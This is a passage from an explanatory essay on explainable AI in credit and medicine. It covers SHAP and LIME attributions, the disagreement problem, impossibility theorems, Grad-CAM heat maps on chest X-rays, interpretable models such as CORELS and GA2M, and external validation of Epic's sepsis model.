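Both calculations are correct. The first explains why she scored 60 instead of 0, and the second why she scored 60 instead of 20. Comparing her with applicants who only just passed, as the commentary on Regulation B suggests, would mean using the second, because 20 is the highest score that passes. SHAP software usually averages over a sample of people. If the sample mixes faultless people with people who have high debt but paid on time, the main reason given for her score switches once the second group makes up more than a fifth of the sample.

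The values can also mislead her about what to do. If she proves that the late payment never happened, her score falls by 40, from 60 to 20, and she gets the loan. The late payment's value is only 25 because it includes the effect of a late payment on somebody with little debt. The second pair of values correctly gives the late payment a value of 40 but gives debt a value of 0, although clearing her debt would lower her score by 50.

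LIME requires such choices too. If it weights all four combinations of faults equally, it also produces 25 and 35. With a very narrow width, it gives almost no weight to the case with no faults and produces values close to 40 and 50.

### Methods that disagree about the same prediction

Data scientists often run several explanation methods on one prediction to see whether the results agree. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who use these methods at American technology and finance companies, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. One interviewee had seen bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

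The researchers then measured how often this happens with six methods, including LIME and a version of SHAP. One of their data sets described 4,937 defendants by seven factors and included risk ratings from COMPAS, software that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. The researchers trained a neural network to reproduce the ratings and compared how the methods ranked the factors. For 10 of the 15 pairs of methods, the two rankings tended to run in opposite directions for several defendants. Agreement was generally worse on German credit data with 20 factors. It was worse still on news articles, where most pairs of methods gave the same rank to fewer than one in ten of the top words. But LIME and SHAP agreed closely about photographs when both scored the same large patches.

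Krishna and colleagues also showed 25 researchers and practitioners pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In about a third of the answers, participants chose a method because of its theory or how recently it was published. In another third, they chose the explanation that better matched their intuition. Relying on intuition is worrying because if a model has learned something absurd, the faithful explanation will look absurd, and these users would discard it.

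The paper also reports that 86% of responses described either an arbitrary rule for resolving disagreements or no method at all. The figure comes from only 14 people who said they had encountered the problem at work, so it does not show how common these practices are in the profession.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) argues that much of the reported disagreement is unsurprising because methods with different value functions or reference cases compute different quantities. The lender example supports this, since 25 and 35 are answers to one question, and 40 and 0 are answers to another. This makes the disagreement less damaging to the methods, but it does not help the applicant much, because her letter would probably list the reasons but not the question they answer.

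### What the impossibility theorems prove

Even if everyone agreed on the reference case, the same attribution could fit very different models. For example, a second lender might also refuse anyone with 30 points or more but score the faults differently.

| | No fault | Late payment only | High debt only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First lender's risk points | 0 | 10 | 20 | 60 |
| Second lender's risk points | 0 | 50 | 60 | 60 |

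For an applicant with both faults, the Shapley values are 25 and 35 at both lenders, measured from the faultless case. At the first lender, removing either fault gets her the loan. At the second, removing the late payment leaves her score unchanged, and clearing the debt lowers it only to 50. Two applicants could therefore receive identical explanations even though one needs to fix only one fault and the other needs to fix both.

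Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues proved a much more general version of this problem in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022, published in PNAS in 2024). Their result covers methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if its values add up to the difference between the model's output for this case and its average output for the reference data. It is linear if, whenever a model adds up separate effects, each factor gets the value it would get on its own. SHAP has both properties, as does Integrated Gradients, a method that adds up the model's responses along a path from a reference case to the real one.

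The theorem also assumes that the factor can vary around the person's actual value and that the reference data include values outside the range the user is asking about. The type of model must be flexible enough to behave one way near this person and quite differently further away. Moderately large neural networks meet this condition.

Suppose a user wants to tell whether raising a factor would raise or lower the output. Her sensitivity is the chance that she recognises a model that lowers it, and her specificity is the chance that she recognises one that raises it. Under these assumptions, no way of reading the attribution can guarantee better than

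specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

She could do equally well by ignoring the explanation and tossing a coin, which would make both figures 50%. The proof works because the values have to account for the whole gap between the person and the reference data. Changing the model's behaviour far from the person can therefore produce any attribution without changing its behaviour near that person.

The theorem shows that, in the worst case, the attribution alone cannot rule out a misleading model. SHAP may still give useful answers for many real models, so Bilodeau and colleagues tested neural networks on eight standard data sets, including one on credit approval. They checked whether the attributions could be used to tell if the model was sensitive to a factor and which way to change it. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing in almost all the experiments. LIME and other local methods,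 which the theorem does not cover, sometimes did much better on tables of data but not on images.

*Feature Responsiveness Scores* (2024) found a similar problem in consumer credit. The factors with the largest SHAP values sometimes included ones that applicants could not change, or that would not have altered the decision if changed.

There are ways around the theorem. Most attribution methods recover a linear model correctly. For a very small change in one factor, a user can look at the gradient, the slope of the model's output at that point. For larger changes, she can run the model repeatedly with altered inputs. Bilodeau and colleagues calculated that, in one example with ten factors and a model whose output changes no faster than its inputs, roughly 20,000 runs would detect over 90% of the relevant sensitivities with no false alarms. For the lender with two faults, a single run without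 the late payment would be enough. But these solutions require access to the model, which the lender has and the applicant usually does not.

### Complex, correlated and retrained models

Günther and colleagues ask how much an explanation narrows down what the model could be. Before seeing the explanation, a user knows only the type of model and its output for one person. Günther and colleagues call an explanation informative if the set of models that fit it is less complex than the set that fitted the output alone. On this definition, an explanation can exclude some models without being informative. For example, the values 25 and 35 show that high debt alone scores 10 points more than a late payment alone, but the first and second lenders both fit that description.

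Günther and colleagues prove that SHAP is uninformative for decision trees in general but informative for trees with few levels. A developer can therefore make an explanation more useful by also disclosing that the model is simple or, for some methods, by showing that the explanation holds for everyone similar to the applicant. Without such additions, Günther and colleagues find it hard to imagine that these methods could satisfy Article 86 of the AI Act. That is their reading of the law, and courts don't have to adopt a definition from learning theory. But deployers still have a practical problem, because the guarantees fail for the models that most need explaining.

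Correlated factors are also hard to rank. Suppose income and savings rise and fall together, so that a model can predict equally well from either. One training run may produce a model that relies on income, and the next a model that relies on savings. A ranking that is faithful to each model will then reverse after retraining, while one that stays the same will be wrong about one of the models. The only other option is to leave the two factors unranked. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), a preprint, presents this result as a theorem with a software-checked proof. The check rules out logical errors, but the theorem's assumptions may still fit real models poorly.

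*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) reports a related result. SHAP can give different attributions to models that make the same predictions, depending on the type of model. Each attribution may be faithful to its own model, but a clinician who reads the attributions as facts about the disease would draw different conclusions depending on which product her hospital had bought.

### Choosing an explanation in a dispute

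The freedom to choose among methods matters most when the organisation giving the explanation has an interest in its content. Suppose the late payment on our applicant's file is a clerical error. If the lender uses a person who paid late but has little debt as the reference case, the Shapley values are 0 for the late payment and 50 for high debt. A letter with these values would give debt as the only reason, and she would never learn about the record she could have disproved. The lender could send this letter without saying anything false about its model, just by picking a convenient reference case, perhaps without noticing.

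*Beware of "Explanations" of AI* gives a more deliberate example, in which a company automatically discards explanations that would reveal its illegal use of sensitive data. People can also make these methods produce harmless-looking explanations for harmful models.

Tests of faithfulness may not settle which explanation is right. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) prove in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that standard tests can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. One test keeps only the factors listed in an explanation and checks whether the output stays the same. Another deletes those factors and checks whether the output changes. If a credit file records the same missed payment twice, an explanation that lists only one of the records could pass the first test, because that record is enough to cause a refusal. It would fail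 the second, because the duplicate remains after the deletion.

They also examine an American bank's proposal to use Shapley values, measured from reference cases, to choose the reasons given in refusal letters. The purpose of these letters and the rules on their content justify some of the bank's choices but leave others open. A lender could therefore follow a respectable procedure and still have some control over what it tells the applicant.

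Agreement among methods would not prove much either. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that different explanation methods agree about them. This might spare data scientists some confusion, but if a company has trained its model this way, agreement is weaker evidence that the explanations are right.

*Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (2026) goes too far in arguing that someone who challenges a LIME or SHAP explanation is challenging only an approximation of the model. If the letter mentions a late payment that never happened, the applicant can get the record corrected however the lender computed its list. The argument is stronger when she accepts the facts but wants to show that the model treats them unfairly, because the lender can reply that the explanation is only approximate. She would then need someone independent to run the model. It would also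 help if a regulator fixed the reference case in advance, so that neither side could choose it after seeing the results.

### Do explanations have to replicate the model?

Hatherley, Aastrup Munch and Bjerring (2025), in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, argue that critics expect too much of these explanations. People rely on doctors' explanations of their own judgements, even though those explanations often differ from the mental process that produced the judgements. Scientists learn from idealised models that are literally false. Similarly, a post-hoc explanation might help a clinician predict how a system will respond to different patients, or give her evidence to justify a decision. Hatherley and colleagues cite experiments in which explanations helped users predict a system's responses, and one in which heat maps made radiologists more accurate.

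Cinà and colleagues defend such methods on similar grounds. They argue that every technology can fail, and that researchers still use significance tests even though many people misuse them. They also point out that a factor in a patient's record, such as glucose, has a clear meaning that a doctor can consider. Still, they recommend using an interpretable model whenever possible.

Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, reject the whole approach of explaining a black-box model with a second, simpler one. They argue that if the simpler model were completely faithful to the original, the original would not have been a black box. Otherwise, the explanation is unfaithful, or nobody knows whether it is faithful. They propose that experts test the system's outputs against real outcomes instead.

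An explanation can be faithful to one aspect of a model without reproducing the whole model, so the dilemma is less decisive than it looks. For example, "Without the late payment, you would have scored 20" is exactly true of the first lender's model and far simpler than the model. Hatherley and colleagues are therefore right that an explanation need not replicate the model's reasoning.

The claim that explanations help people predict a system's responses is harder to defend for SHAP. A person who reads the values 25 and 35 can't tell which of the two lenders she is dealing with, so she can't predict what will happen if she clears the late payment. Experiments may show that users predict some models better with explanations, but the result wouldn't necessarily hold for other models. The comparison with science has the same weakness. Engineers can rely on a simplified formula because others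 have measured where it stops working, but a list of SHAP values normally comes without that information.

Hatherley and colleagues acknowledge a related problem in a footnote. They imagine a manager who cites lack of money when he turns down a proposal, but is really worried about his own role. Lack of money is a good justification, but finding the money would not change his mind. Similarly, a borrower at the second lender could clear her debt because it came first on the list, and still be refused.

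How much an inaccurate score matters depends on what the reader can check. A clinician who sees glucose at the top of a list can repeat the test, and if the original reading was wrong, the explanation has helped even if its score for glucose was inaccurate. It is therefore plausible that such scores are useful prompts for her, though experiments would have to show that they help more often than they distract or falsely reassure. The borrower has no comparable test and finds out whether the explanation was right only by paying off the debt and applying again.

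## Heat maps on medical images

A single pixel of a chest X-ray means nothing by itself, unlike a glucose reading, which a doctor can check by repeating the test. An image 224 pixels wide and high also has about 50,000 pixels, so software shows their scores as a heat map. Researchers use these maps widely, but *Explainable AI in medicine* (Räz, Pahud De Mortanges and Reyes, 2025) reports that studies of them in clinical tasks are still mostly at the research or prototype stage.

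### How gradient maps and Grad-CAM work

The simplest heat map shows the gradient, or slope, at each pixel. If x is the image and S is the model's score for one diagnosis, the map is

E(x) = ∂S/∂x.

The gradient at each pixel is the rate at which the score would change if the pixel became slightly brighter. If brightening a pixel by 0.01 raises the pneumonia score by 0.002, the gradient is 0.2. A colour image has three values per pixel, and software typically keeps the largest of the three gradients, according to the review *Explainable AI in Healthcare*.

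*A Survey on Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Techniques for Visualizing Deep Learning* points out that these maps do not distinguish pixels that support a diagnosis from pixels that count against it. The maps may also look the same whatever the diagnosis. In *Grad-CAM*, Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) tried guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative slopes on the way back through the network. For a photograph of a cat and a dog, the map for "cat" was almost identical to the map for "dog".

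Their alternative, Grad-CAM, works on convolutional networks, which search an image for patterns in successive layers. Each layer produces feature maps, grids of numbers that record how strongly a learned pattern appears in each part of the image. Grad-CAM takes the feature maps of the last such layer, where the patterns are most complex, and works out how much each one matters to diagnosis c:

αₖᶜ = (1/Z) Σᵢ Σⱼ ∂yᶜ/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ

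Here yᶜ is the score for the diagnosis, Aᵏᵢⱼ is the value of feature map k in row i and column j, and Z is the number of cells in the grid. The weight αₖᶜ is therefore the average slope of the score with respect to that feature map. Grad-CAM then adds up the weighted feature maps and replaces every negative total with zero, an operation called ReLU:

Lᶜ = ReLU(Σₖ αₖᶜ Aᵏ)

Suppose two patterns have weights of 0.5 and −0.2. A cell where their values are 4 and 5 gets 0.5 × 4 − 0.2 × 5 = 1, and the software colours it. A cell with values of 1 and 5 gets −0.5, which the software sets to zero, leaving the cell uncoloured. Selvaraju and colleagues drop negative totals because these probably belong to other categories in the image. An uncoloured area may therefore contain evidence against the diagnosis, or nothing relevant.

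The grid is also coarse. In the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues describe, it has 14 × 14 cells, so each cell covers 16 × 16 pixels in an image 224 pixels wide. Software stretches and smooths the grid to fit the image, which makes a red patch look more precise than it is. To get finer detail, Selvaraju and colleagues multiplied the Grad-CAM map by the guided backpropagation map and called the result Guided Grad-CAM.

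### What a red patch means

Suppose a network gives an X-ray a high score for cancer, and the heat map has a red patch over the upper left lung. The patch means that the score depended on something in that area. The map would look the same whether that was a tumour, an old scar or a rib crossing a blood vessel, and whether or not the patient had cancer. Software also often rescales each map to its own highest value, so even a network that barely responded to the image can produce a vivid red patch.

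A map can also show that a correct diagnosis had a bad basis. CHAI's *Causality in Explainable AI*, an article from a British research hub on AI in healthcare, describes a network that correctly identified brain tumours in two scans. An explanation method called ReX highlighted the tumour in one scan and the patient's eyeball in the other. The eyeball caused the network to classify the scan as cancerous, though it did not cause the cancer. The article warns that clinicians may confuse the cause of a classification with the cause of a disease, especially when the highlighted feature fits a familiar medical story.

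### Testing maps by scrambling the model

A heat map cannot help explain a model's decision if the map does not depend on the model. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested for this dependence by replacing a network's weights (the numbers it had adjusted during training) with random ones, one layer at a time, starting nearest the output. After each step they made a new heat map and compared it with the original. If the map barely changes, it cannot be describing anything the network learned.

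Gradient maps and Grad-CAM changed substantially, so they passed. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM did not change, even when every weight was random. Integrated Gradients had a mixed result. The signs of its values almost immediately became unrelated to those in the original map, but a person could still make out the photographed bird in the new one.

In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels on the training images and trained networks to memorise them. These networks got more than 95% of the training images right but did no better than chance on new ones. Guided backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, even though the network had not learned to recognise digits. The researchers compared such maps to the output of an edge detector, which traces outlines in an image without any trained model. A heat map that neatly outlines a lung may likewise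 convince a doctor because it follows the anatomy in the image.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) objected that the results of the original test depend on the images. If a picture contains only one object, a trained network and a random one may both respond to it. The paper instead tested networks trained to identify a particular object in pictures containing several. Guided backpropagation highlighted the right object and passed this modified test. Failing the original test therefore does not prove that a method is useless for every task, but a hospital would need to repeat the test on its own kind of scan.

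Researchers still use the weight test on newer designs. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied it to a transformer, a network that processes an image as a set of patches. This one was built so that people could interpret each patch's contribution, and its maps changed considerably when the researchers randomised the weights. This is encouraging, but the test used general images rather than medical ones, and passing it is only a minimum requirement, because a map can change with the model and still misdescribe it.

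### Comparing maps with radiologists' outlines

Doctors often read the red area of a heat map as the location of the disease. *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (Arun, Gaw and colleagues, 2020) tested how well eight kinds of heat map locate disease in two public collections of chest X-rays. One had 10,675 images, with outlines around any pneumothorax (air around a collapsed lung). The other had 14,863 images, with boxes around any pneumonia.

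Each map's score was the area under its precision-recall curve. A map scores higher for highlighting diseased pixels and lower for highlighting others, and a perfect map scores 1. One comparison was a single map, used for every patient, that averaged all the outlines or boxes in the training and validation images. Another came from separate networks trained specifically to locate the disease.

| | Pneumothorax | Pneumonia |
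|---|---|---|
| Worst heat map method (a smoothed version of Integrated Gradients) | 0.024 | 0.160 |
| The same average map for every patient | 0.142 | 0.465 |
| Best heat map method (XRAI) | 0.224 | 0.519 |
| Network trained to locate the disease | 0.404 | 0.596 |

Only XRAI, which builds its map from regions instead of single pixels, beat the average map on either collection. Grad-CAM did about as well as the average map for pneumothorax and worse for pneumonia. So a doctor looking for pneumonia would have learned more about its location from where it usually occurs than from the Grad-CAM map of her patient.

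On the pneumothorax images, XRAI's maps changed too little when Arun and colleagues randomised the network's weights, so its better localisation may depend more on the image than on the model. Guided backpropagation passed their version of this test on both collections, although it had failed an earlier version in 2018. This is consistent with the objection that the test's result depends on the images, but the different pass mark Arun and colleagues used could also explain the change.

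They then trained the same type of network twice from different starting weights and compared the maps. For pneumothorax, most methods scored below 0.5 on a similarity scale where 1 means identical, while two networks trained to locate the disease scored 0.976. Both maps could still be faithful, as with the retrained model that switched from income to savings. But if a hospital updated its software, the explanations might change even though the diagnoses stayed the same.

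*Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2021) compared how well heat maps and radiologists locate findings on chest X-rays. Two radiologists outlined 10 kinds of finding to provide the reference answers, and a separate group of radiologists outlined them as a human benchmark. The researchers tested seven heat map methods and compared the best, Grad-CAM, with this second group. They counted only X-rays where the network had correctly detected the finding, so that its detection errors would not count against the maps.

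One measure was the hit rate, the share of cases in which the hottest point of the map fell inside the reference outline. In the 2022 version of the preprint, Grad-CAM's hit rate was on average 29% lower than the radiologists'. It was 66% lower for lung lesions, and Grad-CAM generally did worst on findings that were small, complicated in shape or present in several places. Grad-CAM scored higher than the radiologists on two findings when the researchers measured overlap with the whole outline.

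The most striking result concerns support devices, such as tubes and pacemakers. Given one X-ray with a device and one without, the network would score the X-ray with the device higher about 97% of the time. But the hottest point on its map was on the device in only 36% of cases. A reader who judged the network by its maps would have badly underestimated its accuracy. *Solving the 'black box'*, Ridley's article for the radiology news site AuntMinnie, quotes the team's conclusion that such maps are not yet reliable enough to validate individual clinical decisions.

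The maps' poor scores in these studies could be the fault of the network rather than the maps, as Saporta and colleagues acknowledge. Doctors often treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest tube, so a network may learn to recognise the tube. A map that highlighted the tube would then be faithful but score badly, because much of the tube lies outside the outline. The average map scores respectably without explaining any network. These studies therefore mostly measure whether a map is plausible. Plausibility is still the right test if a doctor uses the map to find the disease, but Arun and colleagues recommend using a network trained to locate it instead. That network's outline would be a second prediction and would not explain the first network's diagnosis.

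Both studies used convolutional networks that are now several years old. A more recent comparison, *Medical slice transformer for improved diagnosis and explainability on 3D medical images*, tested Grad-CAM on scans made up of many slices. Without knowing which method had produced each map, a radiologist reviewed 150 Grad-CAM maps from three sets of scans and found that 37 highlighted the right slice and none pointed accurately to the core of the lesion. The exact figures should be treated with some caution because they come from a paper promoting a rival method and rely on one radiologist. The maps also came from a 3D version of ResNet, a convolutional design that Saporta and colleagues had already tested, so they do not show how well Grad-CAM works on newer kinds of network.

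### Explanations that are less reliable for some groups

An average score for explanations can hide differences between groups, just as an average error rate can. *A multi-institutional study using artificial intelligence to provide reliable and fair feedback* (Kiyasseh, Laca and colleagues, 2023) examined software that watches videos of prostate operations and rates how skilfully the surgeon stitches. The software also uses the weight that its network gives each frame to highlight the moments that supposedly mattered most to the rating. A trainee could use these highlights to see what to improve.

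Two trained raters marked the moments in low-skill videos when a surgeon broke a fixed set of rules, such as by repeatedly regrasping the needle. The researchers compared the highlights with these marks, using the same kind of score as Arun and colleagues. At the Californian hospital where they had trained the software, the score for needle handling was about 0.54 for surgeons operating on smaller prostates and 0.47 for those operating on larger ones. The score did not differ between the two groups at a German hospital, and at one in Houston it was better for surgeons operating on larger prostates. Only five surgeons took part in Houston, so the reversal may be due to chance. In a separate exercise with medical students, the highlights were less reliable for men than for women.

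The researchers reduced these gaps by training the software on the raters' marks. For needle handling in California, the overall score rose from 0.488 to 0.677. Scores for needle driving, which varies more between surgeons, improved little. This method teaches the software to highlight what a person would highlight, so it makes the explanations more plausible without showing that the highlighted moments determined the rating. A trainee might still learn more from these explanations. Kiyasseh and colleagues had not yet tested whether the highlights help trainees improve, or whether the gaps between groups cause any harm.

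### How heat maps exposed flawed COVID-19 models

The best argument for heat maps comes from the early months of the pandemic, when many papers reported networks that could detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, found that such networks relied on shortcuts, features that happened to accompany the disease in the training images. Heat maps helped expose these shortcuts by highlighting features such as the markings that hospitals put on X-rays.

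The shortcuts came from how developers had collected the images. If all the COVID-19 X-rays come from one source and the others from elsewhere, a network can succeed by recognising the source. The team worked at the University of Washington's Allen School, which reported in 2021 that they had suspected this before they began. Physics World's *Machine learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable* reports that they built a model typical of dozens of published ones, then audited hundreds of variations of it on thousands of X-rays. The models did worse on images from new sources, and the team investigated why.

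DeGrave and colleagues argue that testing a model at another hospital is not enough, because the shortcut may work there too. If both hospitals use portable X-ray machines for their sickest patients, a network that recognises portable images will look accurate at both. They conclude that explainable AI should be a prerequisite for using such models in clinics. Their evidence strongly supports examining explanations before a hospital adopts a model, but it does not show that a doctor will catch the same fault by looking at the map for one patient.

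An investigator can detect a faulty model more easily than a doctor can, partly because the investigator sees more heat maps at once. Suppose that a sound model's heat maps highlight a corner marking by accident on 30% of images, and that the maps of a model that relies on the marking highlight it on 60%. A doctor who thinks there is a 10% chance that her model has this fault, and then sees one map with a highlighted corner, should raise her estimate only to about 18%. An investigator with 100 maps from each model would expect about 30 highlighted corners from the sound model and 60 from the faulty one, and could easily tell the two models apart.

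Investigators can also test a suspicion by erasing the marking and running the model again. A doctor usually has only the finished map and a few minutes to decide what to do for the patient. Even if she knew that the model relied on the marking, she would not know whether it was wrong about this patient. It could still be right, as the network that relied on the eyeball was about the tumour.

If all the red on a heat map is outside the patient's body, a doctor has good reason to ignore the model's score. But red over the lungs should not reassure her much, because some shortcuts appear there too. A portable X-ray machine affects the whole image, so a network that recognises portable X-rays could produce a red patch where she would look for pneumonia.

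## What a faithful explanation leaves unknown

A person can follow every step of an interpretable model's calculation without learning how often its results are wrong, or for whom. Such models do avoid the problem of faithfulness, because the reader sees the calculation itself, and some researchers therefore want organisations to use them instead of explaining black boxes.

### The case for interpretable models

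*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) is the best-known version of this proposal. A post-hoc explanation that reproduces a black box's output for 90% of people is wrong about the other 10%, and nobody knows who they are. Even an explanation that reproduces every output may use different factors from the model. Age and criminal history correlate with race in American data, so a formula that includes race can imitate a model that doesn't. The news organisation ProPublica fitted such a formula to COMPAS's reoffending scores, and Rudin thinks it was wrong to conclude from this that COMPAS depended on race.

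Complicated models also make user errors more likely. COMPAS needs more than 130 inputs. If staff enter each one wrongly 1% of the time, about 73% of defendants will have at least one error on their form (1 − 0.99¹³⁰). According to Rudin, COMPAS also doesn't account for how serious the current charge is. Judges are supposed to allow for that themselves, but if they can't see the formula, they may not know they need to.

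Rudin's alternative for this task comes from CORELS, a program that searches for the list of rules with the lowest value of

share of past cases misclassified + λ × number of rules.

If λ is 0.01, the program adds a rule only when it lowers the error rate by at least one percentage point. From records in Broward County, Florida, it produced a model that predicts arrest within two years for:

- men aged 18 to 20
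- people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences
- anyone with more than three earlier offences.

It predicts no arrest for everyone else. On the Broward County data, its rates of correct and mistaken predictions were similar to those of COMPAS. A defendant could check his own result in seconds and could object that the first rule counts his sex against him.

Rudin suggests banning black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions wherever an interpretable model performs equally well. A milder rule would only require organisations to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. Even this would help a hospital or court, which otherwise has to take the seller's word that the task needs a black box.

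### Does readability cost accuracy?

DARPA's announcement of its explainable AI programme included a chart in which models became less accurate as they became easier to explain. Rudin points out that the chart was not based on data. She argues that simple and complex methods usually perform about equally well on structured data (tables whose columns have a clear meaning). When she worked on predicting failures in New York's electricity grid, the methods' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed data set. Being able to interpret the results helped more than the choice of method, because it exposed errors in the data, and correcting them improved the predictions.

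The results in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, by Caruana, Lou and colleagues, mostly support Rudin, although the paper starts from the opposite premise, that accurate models usually aren't intelligible. It compares models by AUC, the chance that a model gives a higher score to a random patient who has the outcome than to a random patient who doesn't. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1.

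| | Death from pneumonia | Readmission within 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression (a weighted sum) | 0.843 | 0.752 |
| Random forests (black box) | 0.846 | 0.767 |
| Boosted trees (black box) | 0.849 | 0.784 |
| GA2M (a sum of graphs) | 0.857 | 0.783 |

Caruana and colleagues' own method, GA2M, graphs how each factor raises or lowers the risk, so it can follow curves that a weighted sum cannot. But readable models can still be less accurate. On a different set of pneumonia patients in the 1990s, a neural network scored 0.86 and logistic regression only 0.77. Whether a readable model is less accurate therefore depends partly on how much effort goes into building it. Rudin concedes that building a good one takes more computing and more knowledge of the field, and that many organisations have nobody trained to do it. Her case is also weaker for images, where she agrees that deep learning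 has large advantages, though she thinks developers can build in some kinds of interpretability without losing accuracy.

Models with readable terms also become harder to call "interpretable" as they grow. The pneumonia model has 56 terms, which a diligent expert could study in an afternoon. The readmission model has 4,456. No doctor will read them all, so Caruana and colleagues sort the terms by how much each matters for one patient. Each term is exactly the amount the model adds to the score and doesn't depend on a disputable choice of reference case, but the doctor is again reading only a short list.

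### The pneumonia model that rated asthma as protective

In the mid-1990s, a large American project tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit the high-risk patients and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate models, but the project also tried a program that learned readable rules. One of its rules was that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying.

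The rule that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die than other pneumonia patients was true of the records. This was because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked well. A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to admit would have sent these patients home without the care that had lowered their risk.

The researchers assumed that the neural networks had also learned to rate asthma as protective. They could have fixed this, for example by removing asthma from the data, but they didn't know what else needed fixing. Pregnant women might also have received aggressive treatment, which could have led the networks to rate pregnancy as protective. The researchers therefore chose logistic regression, in which anyone could find the weight for asthma and change it.

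Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the data sets, with 14,199 patients, and fitted a GA2M:

score = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ).

Here β₀ is the baseline score, fⱼ is the graph for factor j, and fᵢⱼ is a grid for a pair of factors, such as age and cancer. The probability of death is 1/(1 + e^(−score)), so a score of −2.2 means a risk of 10%. A fever above 41.5°C adds at least one point, which raises that score to at least −1.2 and the risk to at least 23%.

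The new model also rated asthma as protective, along with chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients too received earlier or more aggressive care. Nobody had noticed this in the 1990s. The rule-learning program hadn't produced rules about chest pain or heart disease, according to AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*. An expert can delete such a term from the model or redraw its graph by hand.

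Testing the model's accuracy would not have exposed the fault. The patients in the test set had received the same intensive care as those in the training set, so the asthma term improved the predictions. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, notes that the unrepaired model is good for a health insurer, which wants to predict what happens under normal care, but not for deciding treatment.

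This is the best evidence that a readable model can prevent harm, but it depended on readers who knew some medicine. The graph showed lower risk for patients with asthma, and someone had to recognise that as absurd and work out the cause. An equally dangerous pattern that matched medical opinion might have stayed in the model. The repair also relied on judgement, because the records contained too few asthma patients who had gone without intensive care to determine the right value for the redrawn graph.

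### Accuracy at a particular hospital

External validation means running a model on people from outside the places where its developers got their data, then comparing its output with what happened to those people. Hundreds of American hospitals used a sepsis warning from Epic, a supplier of electronic health records, before *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) reported such a test. The test covered 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, 7% of which involved sepsis.

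The Epic sepsis model's AUC was 0.63. Epic's own fact sheet had given 0.76 to 0.83, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds*. At an alert threshold within Epic's recommended range, the model flagged 33% of the stays with sepsis and 17% of those without, as Patient Safety Solutions reports. In 1,000 stays, 70 would involve sepsis. The model would flag about 181 stays, 23 of them correctly, and would miss the other 47 cases of sepsis. Clinicians had also spotted many of the flagged patients. Only 7% of patients with sepsis were flagged by the model and missed by clinicians, on the figures in Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*.

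*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* describes this version of the model as a regression with fixed weights, which is among the easiest kinds of model to understand, although Epic kept it proprietary. If Epic had published every weight, a doctor could have worked out any patient's score with a calculator and still not have known that the alerts would miss two thirds of cases. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that validations of this version elsewhere found AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. Some of that range may come from differences in how the studies measured performance. But the weights were the same everywhere, so a faithful explanation of a given patient's score would have been identical at the hospitals where the model performed best and worst.

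A hospital validating the model has to decide what counts as sepsis, and when it began, before it can count the model's errors. One of the Michigan researchers said in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but had defined sepsis by billing codes, which he considered imprecise and not clinically meaningful.

Epic's second version, released in November 2022, uses boosted trees trained on each hospital's data. It seems more accurate than the first version but is harder to interpret. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* found AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92 across four health systems and 227,091 hospital stays, though studies of the two versions differ too much for an exact comparison. Performance still varied considerably between institutions and most alerts were still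 false, so the researchers advise every hospital to run its own validation.

An AUC also doesn't measure how a network performs at the alert threshold. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) trained two networks on X-rays from one American hospital and tested them at Stanford and in Hanoi. At Stanford, one network still ranked patients with fluid in the lungs above most of those without it, with an AUC above 0.82. But at the threshold set on the original hospital's data, the share of patients with fluid in the lungs that it flagged fell from 42% to under 1%. A hospital can correct this by choosing a new threshold, but only if it has checked for the problem.

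Chapagai and colleagues also tested whether heat maps could show which individual outputs were wrong. They measured how strongly each map concentrated on the chest and added this measure to an error detector based on the model's confidence, meaning how far its score was from the threshold. Adding it never improved the detector's AUC by more than about 0.01. For one network, maps concentrated on the chest went with slightly more errors at the original hospital and fewer in Hanoi, so including them made the detector worse in Hanoi. These maps had passed the test of randomising the network's weights, so they did depend on what the network had learned. A radiologist might notice things this one number omits, but the result counts against trying to spot errors by checking that a map highlights the lungs.

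### Equal errors for different groups

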